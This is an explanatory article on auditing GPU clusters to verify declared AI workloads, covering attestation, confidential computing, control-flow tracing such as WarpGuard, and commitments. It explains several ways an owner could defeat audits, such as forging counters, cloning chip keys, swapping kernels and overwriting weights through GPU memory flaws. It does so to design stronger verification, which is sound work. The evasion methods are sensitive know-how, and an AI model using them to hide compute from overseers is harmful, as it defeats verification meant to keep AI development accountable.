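# Why GPUs lack built-in audit support, and how audits are added around them

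## What an audit of a GPU has to establish

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips that carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images, and data centres now use thousands of them to train and run AI models. In a GPU audit, someone other than the owner tries to find out what work the chips did. A customer may want an audit to check that a cloud provider delivered the service it sold. A government may want one before it signs an AI agreement with a rival state.

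A company that runs a cluster of 1,000 GPUs might claim that the cluster did nothing last month except serve one AI model, which a regulator had approved. If an outsider wants to check this, the company is the prover, the party that makes a claim about its GPUs, and the outsider is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways states could check each other's large AI projects, borrows both terms from computer security. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for checking an AI agreement between rival states, includes a similar sample rule, under which an AI system must be on a whitelist before anyone deploys it, even inside the company that built it. The audit has to establish whether the company's claim about its GPUs is true, while the people who test models judge whether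 the model should have been approved.

### Inside a GPU server

A GPU sits in a server whose host processor, an ordinary CPU, runs the operating system and the driver, the software the host uses to control the GPU. When a user's question arrives over the network, the host passes it to the GPU in numerical form and starts the programs (GPU kernels) that compute the answer. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that define the model, are already in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory inside the GPU's package. Circuits for multiplying matrices do most of the arithmetic. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs share the computation and exchange intermediate values over direct links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The answer then travels back through the host to the network.

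Each GPU also runs firmware, low-level software that starts the chip and manages its operation. The vendor signs this firmware and keeps its source code closed (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*), so it is the hardest layer for the company to rewrite. The company controls nearly everything else. It administers the host, chooses the driver and the programs, and plugs in the cables.

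### Four questions

The company's one sentence about last month contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. **Which devices are present?** The verifier needs to know that the cluster consists of the 1,000 GPUs on the company's list, in the place where the company says they are. No single component holds a map of the cluster. Network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).
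2. **Which software was loaded?** This covers the firmware, the driver, the program that serves the model, and the weights themselves. Attestation, a signed report from a device on the hardware and software present, can supply part of the answer.
3. **Did the GPUs carry out the stated computation correctly?** The company could load the approved model and still send its users answers from a cheaper one. To rule that out, the verifier has to connect particular answers to the approved weights, for instance by repeating the computation.
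4. **Did anything undeclared also run?** The cluster may have served the approved model faithfully all month and trained a forbidden one at night.

Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish between checking that declared uses of computing power are accurate and checking that no undeclared uses exist. They also worry that the company could have a second, undeclared cluster, which even a perfect audit of the first would miss. They observe that a rational cheater will target the check least likely to catch it. If three of the checks each catch a violation 99% of the time and the remaining one catches it 20% of the time, the verifier should expect to catch a violation only about 20% of the time.

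### Why undeclared work is the hardest to exclude

For the first three questions, the company can show a chip, a signed report, and an answer that comes out the same when someone recomputes it. For the fourth, it has to show that no other computation ran on any chip during the whole month. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verifiable computing as letting a prover show that a computation took place, but not that no other operations did. Even a flawless mathematical proof for every answer the cluster gave last month would therefore not reveal the night-time training run.

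Idle GPU time can leave room for a large hidden job. Over 30 days, 1,000 GPUs offer 720,000 GPU-hours. If serving the approved model takes 60% of them and the rest are idle because demand falls at night, the remaining 288,000 GPU-hours equal a separate cluster of 400 GPUs running for the entire month. A hidden job can also run at the same time as declared work. In experiments on a single NVIDIA H200, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran training as a second process beside the declared work and set it to take a quarter, a half or three quarters of the shared time.

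Random sampling makes the third question practical to answer, but it does not work for the fourth. If a fraction *f* of the company's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks expose a misreporting rate of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however many records there are in total. But the verifier samples only from records of declared work, so the sample cannot include the hidden training run, which has no record.

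That leaves two broad approaches. The verifier can measure something that all work consumes, such as electricity or time, and subtract what the declared work needed. The subtraction is only as accurate as the verifier's knowledge of how much each operation uses, and for electricity that knowledge is poor. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes that power readings alone limit hidden computation only weakly. Its calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, because a power meter cannot confirm it, so a verifier who relies on power needs other evidence for the third question. The other approach is to let the hidden job run but keep its results from leaving undetected. Cankaya and colleagues propose to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves the data centre, so that the company could not send a secretly trained model out over the monitored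 cables without leaving evidence.

### The owner as the adversary

An audit has to protect an outsider from the GPU's owner, whereas ordinary computer security protects the owner from intruders. The owner has administrator rights on the host and can open the case. Administrator rights are enough to reset, forge or suppress the GPU's own activity counters, as Monfared and colleagues note. Physical access is a greater threat. According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, AI chips already contain many useful security features, but manufacturers do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

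Using a cryptographic key to check a chip's location works only if the chip's owner cannot read the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a check in which a server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a private key that no other chip has. The delay gives an estimate of the distance between the server and the chip. An owner who can read the key can load it onto a second chip, leave that one to answer the challenges, and ship the first abroad.

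The company also has reasons to distrust the verifier. A verifier with free access to the company's servers could copy its valuable model weights and its users' private requests. The working draft also assumes the worst about the verifier, that it wants to steal the prover's secrets. A prover is unlikely to agree to an audit that requires full disclosure.

How strong the audit must be depends on what the prover would do to defeat it. At the mild end, the provider is careless or wants to save money. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives the typical case of a service that quietly runs a smaller or more heavily quantized model than the one it advertises. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Such a provider will edit a configuration file but is unlikely to take a chip apart in a laboratory.

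A covert adversary will cheat only if it expects not to be caught. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* applies it to AI. If *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the penalty for getting caught and *G* the gain from cheating, the adversary stays honest as long as *p* × *C* is larger than *G*. A modest rate of random checks may therefore be enough when the penalty is heavy, even if cheating remains possible. But a failed check could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, and a company that can plausibly blame a malfunction has less reason to fear the penalty. The draft therefore proposes that both sides agree in advance on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

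The most capable opponent is a state. In the draft's worst case, a government works with all its domestic companies and has the best cyberattack capabilities in the world. It can build a copy of the audit equipment and rehearse attacks on it in secret until one works reliably. It may also get access to the chips before anyone installs them. Researchers have built hardware trojans by changing only the dopants, the trace impurities that give transistors their electrical properties. This adds no circuitry for an inspector to find. The draft still expects a state to behave as a covert adversary, because members of an agreement would want to hide any evasion. An audit therefore has to cope with both the state's means and its motive to stay hidden. CNAS ranks settings by motive, as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. It thinks tamper-evident hardware, on which any interference leaves an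 indelible trace, could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

### Commitments and roots of trust

Most audit designs use a commitment to give the verifier evidence while keeping the company's data secret. The commitment is usually made with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. In the running example, the company would hash each request together with its answer and hand over only the hashes. A hash reveals practically nothing about a record that is hard to guess. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the company has to produce the matching records inside a computing environment that releases only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. If a record still hashes to the same value, the company has not altered it since handing over the hash.

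A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but it doesn't show that the record was true to begin with. If the company's own software computes the hashes, the company can invent a log, hash it, and present the same false log later. Cankaya and colleagues therefore move the hashing from the company's servers to network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable as it passes.

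The verifier then depends on the taps, so it needs a reason to trust them. Every chain of evidence ends at a component or assumption that nobody checks further, called the root of trust. For a signed report from a GPU, the root is the private key in the chip, along with the manufacturer that put it there. A customer in a commercial dispute may accept that root, but a government that suspects the manufacturer of working for its rival will not, so the working draft does not rely on any single chain of trust. Cankaya and colleagues use simple optics as their root. Passive splitters send the same light to both parties, so the company can confirm that the verifier's taps emit correct hashes and nothing else. The design contains no processor that both sides must trust. It does assume physical surveillance of the building, since a cable that bypasses the taps would defeat it.

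### Where the evidence arises, and when the audit arrives

Audit designs differ in where their evidence comes from and, separately, in when the audit function is added. An overlay audit leaves the chip's design unchanged and takes its evidence from software or equipment around the chip. An integrated audit takes its evidence from circuits or firmware designed into the chip, its package or its board. Either kind can be factory-fitted, meaning the function is there when the hardware is delivered, or retrofitted, meaning somebody adds it later, although people often assume that an audit inside the chip requires new chips.

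The line between overlay and integrated is not the one that every author draws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, describe a "guarantee processor" on the same device as the AI chip, which would make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Baker and colleagues list this proposal among off-chip devices. With the board counted as part of the product, it is integrated. All four combinations exist, at least as proposals:

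| | Factory-fitted | Retrofit |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlay** | Sealed container with ordinary AI chips inside (Harack and colleagues) | Current probe clamped to a GPU's power supply (Kimpson) |
| **Integrated** | Guarantee processor on the device (Aarne and Petrie) | Firmware update for exported chips (CNAS) |

The container is a small data centre in a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect the hardware in a controlled setting, close the enclosure and switch on sensors that report tampering. The owner could then move the container without telling the verifier, which would appeal to a military user. The firmware update would add an early form of operating licence to chips sold abroad, and a chip would stop working if its licence key was not renewed. A licence restricts use but does not record it, so it is only similar to an audit, but it shows how a vendor could add a function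 to a chip after selling it. A function added this way can be no more secure than the chip itself.

Where the evidence is produced largely determines whom the verifier must trust and how much detail it gets. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to give the fullest view of a chip's work, but these features rely on suppliers that the verifier may not trust. When audit support is added determines which chips it covers and how soon. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to secure new chips adequately. The working draft calls for a system that both sides can deploy within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors, so it considers only retrofits.

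## How a GPU runs a job and why it leaves no trustworthy record

When a user asks the company's approved model a question, the program that serves the model launches a series of GPU kernels. A useful record of a kernel would link the code that ran to the data it read and the result it produced, and the owner could not alter that record. On current chips, no step between the host program and the GPU's arithmetic circuits produces such a record.

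### From the host program to the doorbell

A kernel begins as machine code bundled into the serving program's file. To launch it, the program calls a function of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. The call specifies the kernel, the addresses of its inputs and the launch configuration (how many threads to start and how to group them). The CUDA runtime then picks the version of the code that fits the GPU model and copies it into GPU memory. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the runtime does not check that this code is the kernel the program was supposed to launch. Until it is copied, the code is stored as data in ordinary host memory, so any software with write access can patch it or replace it with another kernel. The launch then goes ahead as usual, and no log remains unless the owner's software writes one.

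The driver takes over from there. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed what it does on a server with an NVIDIA A40. The driver comes in two parts. One runs inside the operating system, and NVIDIA has published its source code. The other runs inside the serving program's own process, handles most requests and remains closed. To submit work, the closed part goes through three steps:

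1. It translates the CUDA call into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer called the pushbuffer.
2. It adds an 8-byte entry to a queue that the GPU reads. The entry gives the address and length of the new commands.
3. It writes a number to the doorbell, a register on the GPU, to announce which queue has new work.

The queue is a ring, so later entries overwrite earlier ones. The doorbell keeps no record either; Yan and colleagues always got zero when they read it back.

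For speed, the closed part of the driver writes to the doorbell directly, without calling the operating system. Individual kernel launches therefore do not pass through the operating system, where an auditor might expect to log them. Yan and colleagues had to change the open part of the driver so that every write to the doorbell triggered a hardware watchpoint, a CPU debugging feature that interrupts a program when it accesses a chosen address. While the program was halted, they copied the new commands in full. The company could install the same logger on its cluster, but anyone who can install it can also remove it or edit its output.

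The log would also be hard to interpret. CUDA lets a program prepare a chain of kernels, called a CUDA graph, and launch it as one unit. Under CUDA 13.0, launching a graph of 2,000 kernels took a single doorbell write and 2,216 bytes of commands, or about one byte per kernel. Many of those commands use internal terms that NVIDIA has not explained publicly. A log of doorbell writes therefore records submissions, each of which may contain any number of kernels. A log of CUDA calls can miss work. Yan and colleagues wrote their own commands into the buffers, rang the doorbell and moved data to the GPU without any CUDA call. They did this only for data transfers, but kernel launches use the same path.

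### On the chip

An engine at the front of the GPU fetches the queue entry, then the commands, and passes them to the circuits that compute or the circuits that copy data. In the threat model of *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023), a timing-based check of GPU code, an administrator on the host can alter these commands, including the kernel's address and parameters. The driver also sends management commands. When confidential computing is on, these are encrypted, and the GPU's system processor verifies the integrity of each one before executing it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). This catches tampering on the way to the GPU, but the driver still decides what to send.

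The compute circuits spread the kernel's threads over the streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that execute them. A large GPU has more than a hundred SMs. Each SM runs threads in groups of 32, called warps, and the threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. The instructions are stored in the same GPU memory as the weights and the users' requests.

Computers divide memory into pages and keep a table with an entry for each page. On most CPUs, the entry's permission bits allow the processor either to write to a page or to execute its contents as code, but not both. In *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024) found that NVIDIA GPUs lack this protection. The GPUs' page table entries have no bit for execute permission, and their read-only bit was never set, even for pages that held code. When the researchers redirected a running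 kernel into a data buffer, the GPU executed the data as code. They confirmed the weakness on four generations of chips (Volta, Turing, Ampere and Ada Lovelace), with drivers released between 2021 and 2024.

A check of code or weights at load time therefore describes only that moment. Guo and colleagues planted a buffer overflow, a bug that lets input spill into neighbouring memory, in software that ran image classifiers. They had not found such a bug in existing AI frameworks. A crafted request then rewrote weights in GPU memory. Changing a tenth of the weights in the first layer of one model, ResNet-18, cut its accuracy from 87% to 10%, the same as guessing among the test's ten classes. A report made at load time would have correctly described the original weights, but the answers no longer came from those weights. The company in the running example doesn't need a bug, since its own programs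 can write to GPU memory.

Before a kernel runs, the driver chooses a number and a memory address. The GPU writes the number to that address when the kernel finishes, and the host program waits for it to appear. The GPU can also add a timestamp with nanosecond resolution. This is the closest thing to a receipt in the launch path, but it has no signature and contains nothing about the code, the inputs or the result. Software on the host could also write the same number to the same address. The answer then goes back to the user, and the next kernel reuses the memory.

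### Counters under the owner's control

GPUs have performance counters that tally events such as executed instructions and memory accesses, and engineers use them to find out why a program is slow. Monfared and colleagues claim that an administrator can tamper with these counters. They cite no test, but NVIDIA's documentation supports a good part of the claim. According to an older manual for NVIDIA's management library, statistics on each process's GPU use are stored in the driver and are lost when the driver unloads. An administrator can also clear the statistics of processes that have ended. NVIDIA's command-line tool can reset the counters for memory errors, according to the current documentation. NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page for a common error message, shows that the system administrator can deny ordinary users access to the performance counters.

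Resetting and withholding are documented for at least some counters. It is easy to infer that counters can also be forged, because their values reach the verifier through the driver and through host software that the owner can replace, without a signature from the chip. Even correct counters would be of limited use, because they show how busy a GPU was but not which model it was working on.

### Branch tracing on CPUs and GPUs

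A more informative record would show the path a program took through its code. Many CPUs can produce one. Intel Processor Trace and Arm's CoreSight are circuits that record which way a program goes at each branch, a point where it can continue in more than one way. Anyone who has the program and this record can reconstruct which instructions ran. In the studies that Lindenmeier and colleagues cite, monitoring based on these circuits slowed programs by less than 5%. The operating system normally switches the tracing on and off, so the circuits alone cannot force an owner to keep a record. But they give designers a way to collect evidence with little slowdown, which other hardware can protect.

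Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent on NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's help page mentions a "Hardware Event System" for developers, so the chips may contain more than the public documentation describes. AMD offers a partial equivalent. According to AMD's *Using thread trace*, its GPUs can record the exact execution path of a wave, AMD's counterpart to a warp. The tool covers one compute unit (AMD's counterpart to an SM) in each larger block of the chip. By default, it traces a kernel only the first time it runs. The trace buffer is typically 96 MB, and tracing too many blocks at once can fill it or lose data. Profiling software on the host starts the trace and chooses what it covers, which suits a developer looking for a slow instruction but also lets an owner hide work by tracing something else.

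### WarpGuard

Without tracing circuits, a GPU depends on software to record what it runs. WarpGuard, a system from July 2026, takes software recording further than earlier work. Five of its six authors work at NVIDIA. It extends control-flow attestation, a technique for CPUs, to programs that run on a CPU and a GPU together. The technique starts from a control-flow graph, a map of the paths a program may take. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions with no branch in the middle, and each edge is a permitted step from one block to another. The running program produces a trace of the blocks it enters, and a checker compares the trace with the graph.

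The authors have robots in mind. A robot's host processor picks an AI model to suit the situation and launches it on the GPU, and a separate safety monitor should stop the robot if something else runs. The attacker feeds the robot malicious sensor data to exploit bugs in its programs. Lindenmeier and colleagues distinguish five classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker changes | What should give the attack away | Evidence |
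|---|---|---|---|
| A | Path of the CPU program | A step missing from the CPU program's graph | Left to earlier CPU systems |
| B | Path inside a GPU kernel | A step missing from the kernel's graph | Detected in a test |
| C | Code of a kernel before it reaches the GPU | A hash that matches no known kernel | Argued |
| D | Which of the program's kernels a call launches | A known hash in the wrong place | Argued |
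| E | Number and grouping of threads | A launch configuration not allowed at that call | Argued |

Class D is the most relevant to audits. An attacker could replace the robot's obstacle detector with another of its legitimate models, one that reports "no obstacle" for most inputs. Both kernels are genuine and run correctly, so separate traces of the CPU and the GPU would look normal. WarpGuard therefore records which line of the CPU program requested each launch and keeps a list of the kernels allowed at that line.

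WarpGuard traces a kernel by rewriting its machine code at runtime to insert a short recording routine at the start of every basic block. A trace for each thread would be far too large, but the threads of a warp normally execute together, so one thread writes a record for all 32. This cuts the volume by a factor of up to 32. If a branch splits the warp, the hardware runs the two groups one after the other, and each group writes its own record. Each 16-byte record has eight bytes that identify the function and the block within it, four that identify the SM and the warp, and a final four that show which threads were active, with one bit per thread. The checker looks for the block in the kernel's graph, then for an edge to it from the previous block.

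The edge matters, as the authors' one attack test shows. They reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues in which an overflow makes a function return to the wrong place, so that the kernel runs a second function it should never call. The second function belonged to the same kernel, so its blocks were in the graph and passed the first check. But the graph had no edge from the end of one function to the start of the other, and the checker raised the alarm. (The authors had added a call that never executes, so that their tool would include the second function.)

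The evidence for the remaining classes is weaker. The prototype collects CPU traces but doesn't check them, and it prints a list of launches that a person has to compare with what was allowed. It identifies kernels with a 64-bit hash called FNV-1a, which is fast, but someone could deliberately construct a second kernel with the same hash. A serious audit would need a cryptographic hash, which is an easy change.

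Lindenmeier and colleagues measured the slowdown on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and other devices, with 8 GB of memory shared by the CPU and GPU. A suite of scientific programs ran between 2.4 and 128 times slower when every block was traced, and 39 times slower on average. Tracing only the start of each function reduced the average to 27 times slower. Eight AI models ran between 15.5 and 120 times slower with block tracing, and between 1.9 and 6.9 times slower with function tracing. Most of the slowdown came from the tools that rewrite the code, even when the inserted routine did nothing. For two of the models, though, the CPU could not keep up with the number of records it had to collect and check. The researchers call the overheads moderate, which may be fair for a robot with capacity to spare, but a cloud provider would need roughly two to seven times as many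 GPUs to run the same AI models with function tracing.

For the audit in the running example, WarpGuard's overhead is a smaller problem than its reliance on software the company controls. WarpGuard protects an honest owner from an attacker who gets into an application, and it works only if the operating system, the GPU driver, the CUDA runtime and the program that collects the traces are trustworthy. The company controls all of these, so it could send the checker a flawless trace of the approved model while the GPUs train another one.

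Control flow also reveals little about data. If the company replaced the approved weights with others of the same shape, the same kernels would usually take the same path and produce the same trace. The paper excludes attacks that alter only data on the GPU. It also excludes kernels that AI frameworks such as PyTorch compile at run time, because no graph exists for them in advance.

Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest two kinds of circuit for future GPUs, a hash engine that condenses the trace on the chip and a circuit that sends the trace straight into protected CPU memory. How practical either would be depends largely on how much data a GPU would have to record.

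### How much there would be to record

The volume of a full trace has a rough upper bound. Take a data-centre GPU with 132 SMs that run at 1.7 GHz, and assume that each SM starts four warp instructions per cycle. If the chip writes one 16-byte record for every 20 warp instructions, about the length of a short basic block, it produces

132 × 4 × 1.7 billion ÷ 20 × 16 bytes ≈ 0.72 terabytes per second.

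Yan and colleagues measured 22 GiB/s (about 24 gigabytes per second) between the host and their A40 GPU over fourth-generation PCIe. Sending the trace would take about 30 times that bandwidth, and still about 15 times what the next generation of PCIe provides, since it doubles the speed. The gap is smaller in some newer products, which connect the CPU and GPU through a much faster link. Even with a fast enough link, storage would be a problem, because one GPU would produce 62 petabytes of trace a day.

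Real programs would stay well below this bound because SMs often wait for data, and a single matrix instruction can occupy the arithmetic circuits for many cycles. But even on the Jetson's modest hardware, one of the scientific programs generated 2.52 billion records, or about 40 gigabytes.

A more compact format would help more than a faster link. WarpGuard's records give the location of every block. If all 32 threads take the same direction at a branch, one bit is enough to record it, and anyone with the code can work out the rest. At one bit per record, the same upper bound falls to 5.6 gigabytes per second, about a quarter of the A40's link. This figure is optimistic, because threads that take different directions would need more bits. A full trace of GPU control flow would therefore take substantial bandwidth, but it looks possible if dedicated circuits produce it.

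Hashing everything that moves between the GPU and its high-bandwidth memory would cover the weights, which control flow misses, but it is much harder. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, processes data in 64-byte blocks and needs 64 rounds for each block. A simple circuit that completes one round per clock cycle therefore hashes one byte per cycle, or 1.7 gigabytes per second at 1.7 GHz. If the memory delivers 3 terabytes per second, the chip would need almost 1,800 of these circuits to keep up. Larger circuits could do several rounds per cycle, which would reduce the number of circuits but not the total work.

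Even with enough hash engines, the verifier would have no reference hash to compare the result with. Thousands of threads compete for the memory, and the order of their accesses can change between runs, so two honest runs of the same job could give different hashes. Lindenmeier and colleagues see a similar problem with hashing their traces, because working out the valid hashes in advance can be infeasible when the inputs vary. A single hash at the end also cannot show where in a long run something went wrong.

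Hashing only what crosses the link between host and GPU would take far less hardware, about 14 of the simple circuits at the A40's speed. The record would identify the weights as they were loaded, along with the requests and answers. It would not show what the GPU did between a request and its answer, and it would miss data that arrives from other GPUs over direct links.

### One chip and a job spread over thousands

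Even if every GPU kept a perfect record of its own work, a single record would not tell the verifier what the cluster was doing. More than 90% of the arithmetic in large language models involves multiplying matrices, according to studies that Monfared and colleagues cite, and this holds for both training and answering questions. When a job runs on 1,000 GPUs, each one holds only a slice of the weights. The verifier would have to look at the host software and all the chips together to learn which model the slice belongs to and what the job is for.

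The scale of a job also can't be seen from one chip. A training run that occupies 1,000 GPUs for 30 days uses 720 hours on each GPU, the same as 30 days of small, unrelated jobs would. If a rule limits the total computation that goes into one model, inspecting a single chip can't show whether a company has broken it.

To reconstruct the whole job, the verifier would have to combine records from every GPU, which would require a way to put them in order and proof that what one chip sent is what another received. WarpGuard solves a small version of this problem by numbering each launch and using the number to match the CPU's record with the GPU's. A cluster would need the same kind of matching for every transfer between thousands of chips. If a GPU's record were missing, part of another job could have run on that GPU, and the verifier would notice the missing record only if it already had a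 complete list of the chips.

### Why vendors have not closed the gap

People commonly give four commercial reasons why GPUs lack built-in audit support: audit circuits would take up chip area, they would slow the chip down, vendors keep their firmware closed, and few buyers ask for the feature. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Speed is the best-documented reason GPUs lack built-in audit support, but most of the evidence concerns software. The driver bypasses the operating system at each launch to save time, and WarpGuard shows how much recording control flow slows a program without hardware support. WarpGuard also reports that the GPU became less responsive when the SMs had to hash the traces. This evidence doesn't show that dedicated recording circuits would be slow. They aren't slow on CPUs, although a CPU has far fewer threads to follow.

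The claim about chip area is an inference. Hundreds of hash engines would take space that a vendor could otherwise use for arithmetic, which is what customers pay for. A compact branch trace would need much less space, and AMD already builds tracing circuits into its data-centre GPUs. These circuits cover only a small part of the chip at a time, which is enough for debugging. Chip area may therefore explain why no GPU records everything, but it explains less well why no GPU keeps a small, sealed log of the kernels it has launched.

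NVIDIA's firmware and much of its driver are closed, so outsiders cannot add their own log or check one that NVIDIA added. This is one reason nobody else has built a log, but it would not stop NVIDIA from building one.

Buyer demand is probably the most important of the four reasons, though it is also an inference. The customer who pays for a GPU is usually its owner or someone renting from the owner, while this kind of audit serves a third party. Detailed records can also put buyers off. NVIDIA links the restrictions on its performance counters to a security notice it issued in response to outside research, and a full trace would reveal more about a customer's model than the counters do. When NVIDIA researchers did propose tracing circuits, they were for robots, whose owners have a reason to pay for the record because they want to know when the machine runs the wrong program.

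## What current GPUs can attest

GPUs keep no trustworthy record of their work, but recent NVIDIA models can prove which chip they are and which firmware they run. NVIDIA developed this for confidential computing, which lets a customer use a rented machine without trusting the cloud provider that operates it. For example, a hospital could process patient records on a provider's GPU in a way that the provider's administrators cannot read them. The hospital's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that is isolated from the machine's operating system and can attest to the code loaded in it.

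The hospital writes its own software and suspects only the provider. In the running example of an audit, the company both operates the machines and writes the software inside the TEE, so the verifier has reason to doubt both. A signed report from the chip helps the verifier check the hardware and firmware, but the verifier also has to learn exactly which software the company loaded.

### From a fused key to a signed report

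NVIDIA's H100, from the 2022 Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a full confidential computing mode. Its evidence starts with secure boot. When the GPU powers up, a small security processor runs code that NVIDIA permanently fixed in the chip. This code checks NVIDIA's digital signature on the next piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. Each later piece must pass the same kind of check. Some boards also have a separate Microchip controller that checks the first piece of firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

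Secure boot prevents the company from running its own firmware on the GPU. It doesn't tell an outsider which of NVIDIA's signed versions is running, and an old version may have a known flaw. The GPU therefore also measures its firmware, which means that it hashes each component and stores the result in one of 64 protected slots. Software can't overwrite a slot. It can only extend it:

new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

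Every earlier step affects the final value. NVIDIA measures the firmware and some important registers, but not all of memory, because nobody could prepare reference values for so much changing data.

The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from a fused secret and the firmware measurements. Different firmware therefore leads to a different attestation key. The GPU certifies this key with a private key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check signatures.

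To check a GPU, the verifier's software goes through five steps:

1. It sends the GPU a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
2. It receives a signed report with the GPU's measurements.
3. It follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an online NVIDIA service whether any of them has lost its validity.
4. It checks the signature and the nonce.
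5. It compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

Without the nonce, the company could save a report from a time when it was behaving honestly and resend it whenever the verifier asked for one. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a nonce mismatch as one reason verification fails.

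### The encrypted channel to the CPU

The GPU's confidential mode works only with a TEE on the server's CPU. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the hypervisor, the host software that runs it. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and by default a GPU can't access that memory directly.

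NVIDIA's driver runs inside this confidential virtual machine. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which keeps the secret safe even if the host reads every message. They then derive separate keys from this secret for each kind of traffic. The list in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* includes 44 keys for an H100.

To send data, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of host memory where the company's administrators can read only the encrypted form. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the vendor, describes how the channel resists tampering. Every message carries a tag computed with the key, which exposes any change. Both ends also count the messages, so an old message sent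 a second time fails the check.

GPU kernels travel through the same channel, so the host can no longer swap a kernel on its way to the GPU, although software inside the virtual machine still can. A firewall on the GPU also blocks the host from the protected memory and from most control registers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* tested this by reading all 4.2 million register locations from the host. With the mode on, 1,042 of them still returned a value other than zero or an error code, and no public documentation explains what each one does.

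Inside the GPU, code and data are unencrypted, so computation runs at normal speed. The link to the CPU is slower. During early access to the mode, NVIDIA put the link's speed at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, limited by the CPU's encryption. Yan and colleagues measured about 24 gigabytes per second on an A40 without encryption. Loading 100 gigabytes of weights at 4 gigabytes per second takes 25 seconds. This would barely affect a service that loads its model once and then exchanges short texts with users, but it would noticeably slow a job that constantly moves data between CPU and GPU.

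### From Ampere to Rubin

NVIDIA added these features over several generations. Its GPUs have authenticated their firmware since Volta, and NVIDIA lists encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and protection against fault injection as additions in Turing and Ampere. Hopper added measured boot. NVIDIA and Microsoft also tested a partial confidential mode on Ampere, which could keep data secret but not code, and could not protect either from tampering.

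| Generation | Evidence and protection | Several GPUs together |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | Authenticated firmware, no measured boot | No full confidential mode |
| Hopper | Measured boot, signed report, encrypted link to the CPU | Eight GPUs in one virtual machine, with unencrypted traffic between them |
| Blackwell | As Hopper, with an optional faster encrypted link | Up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, with encrypted traffic between them |
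| Rubin | Confidential mode on the GPU, attestation in switches and network cards | A rack of 72 GPUs, according to NVIDIA |

Blackwell's faster link uses two industry standards, TDISP and IDE. They extend the CPU's TEE to the GPU and encrypt the connection in hardware, so data no longer has to pass through bounce buffers. The CPU and any switch between it and the GPU must also support these standards.

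When a model is spread over several GPUs, the verifier needs evidence about the whole group. Google Cloud defines three kinds of NVIDIA report for its confidential computing service, one for a single GPU and two for groups. Switches between GPUs can also attest. No single component holds a full map of the cluster, but NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* includes an optional list of a switch's connections to GPUs, which gives the verifier a small part of that map.

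For the Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises nearly the speed of unencrypted operation across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. NVIDIA says the rack, which combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, is in full production. 1,000 GPUs would fill 14 such racks, connected by ordinary networking. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers attestation for the rack's internal switches and for several generations of network cards, and NVIDIA says the newest cards can also encrypt traffic between GPUs. These claims all come from NVIDIA, and the independent examination in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* covered a single H100 and discussed multi-GPU support only in theory.

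AMD supplies the CPU in this arrangement. Its server processors with SEV-SNP can host the confidential virtual machine that controls an NVIDIA GPU, and the H100 experiments used such a processor.

### One report against the four questions

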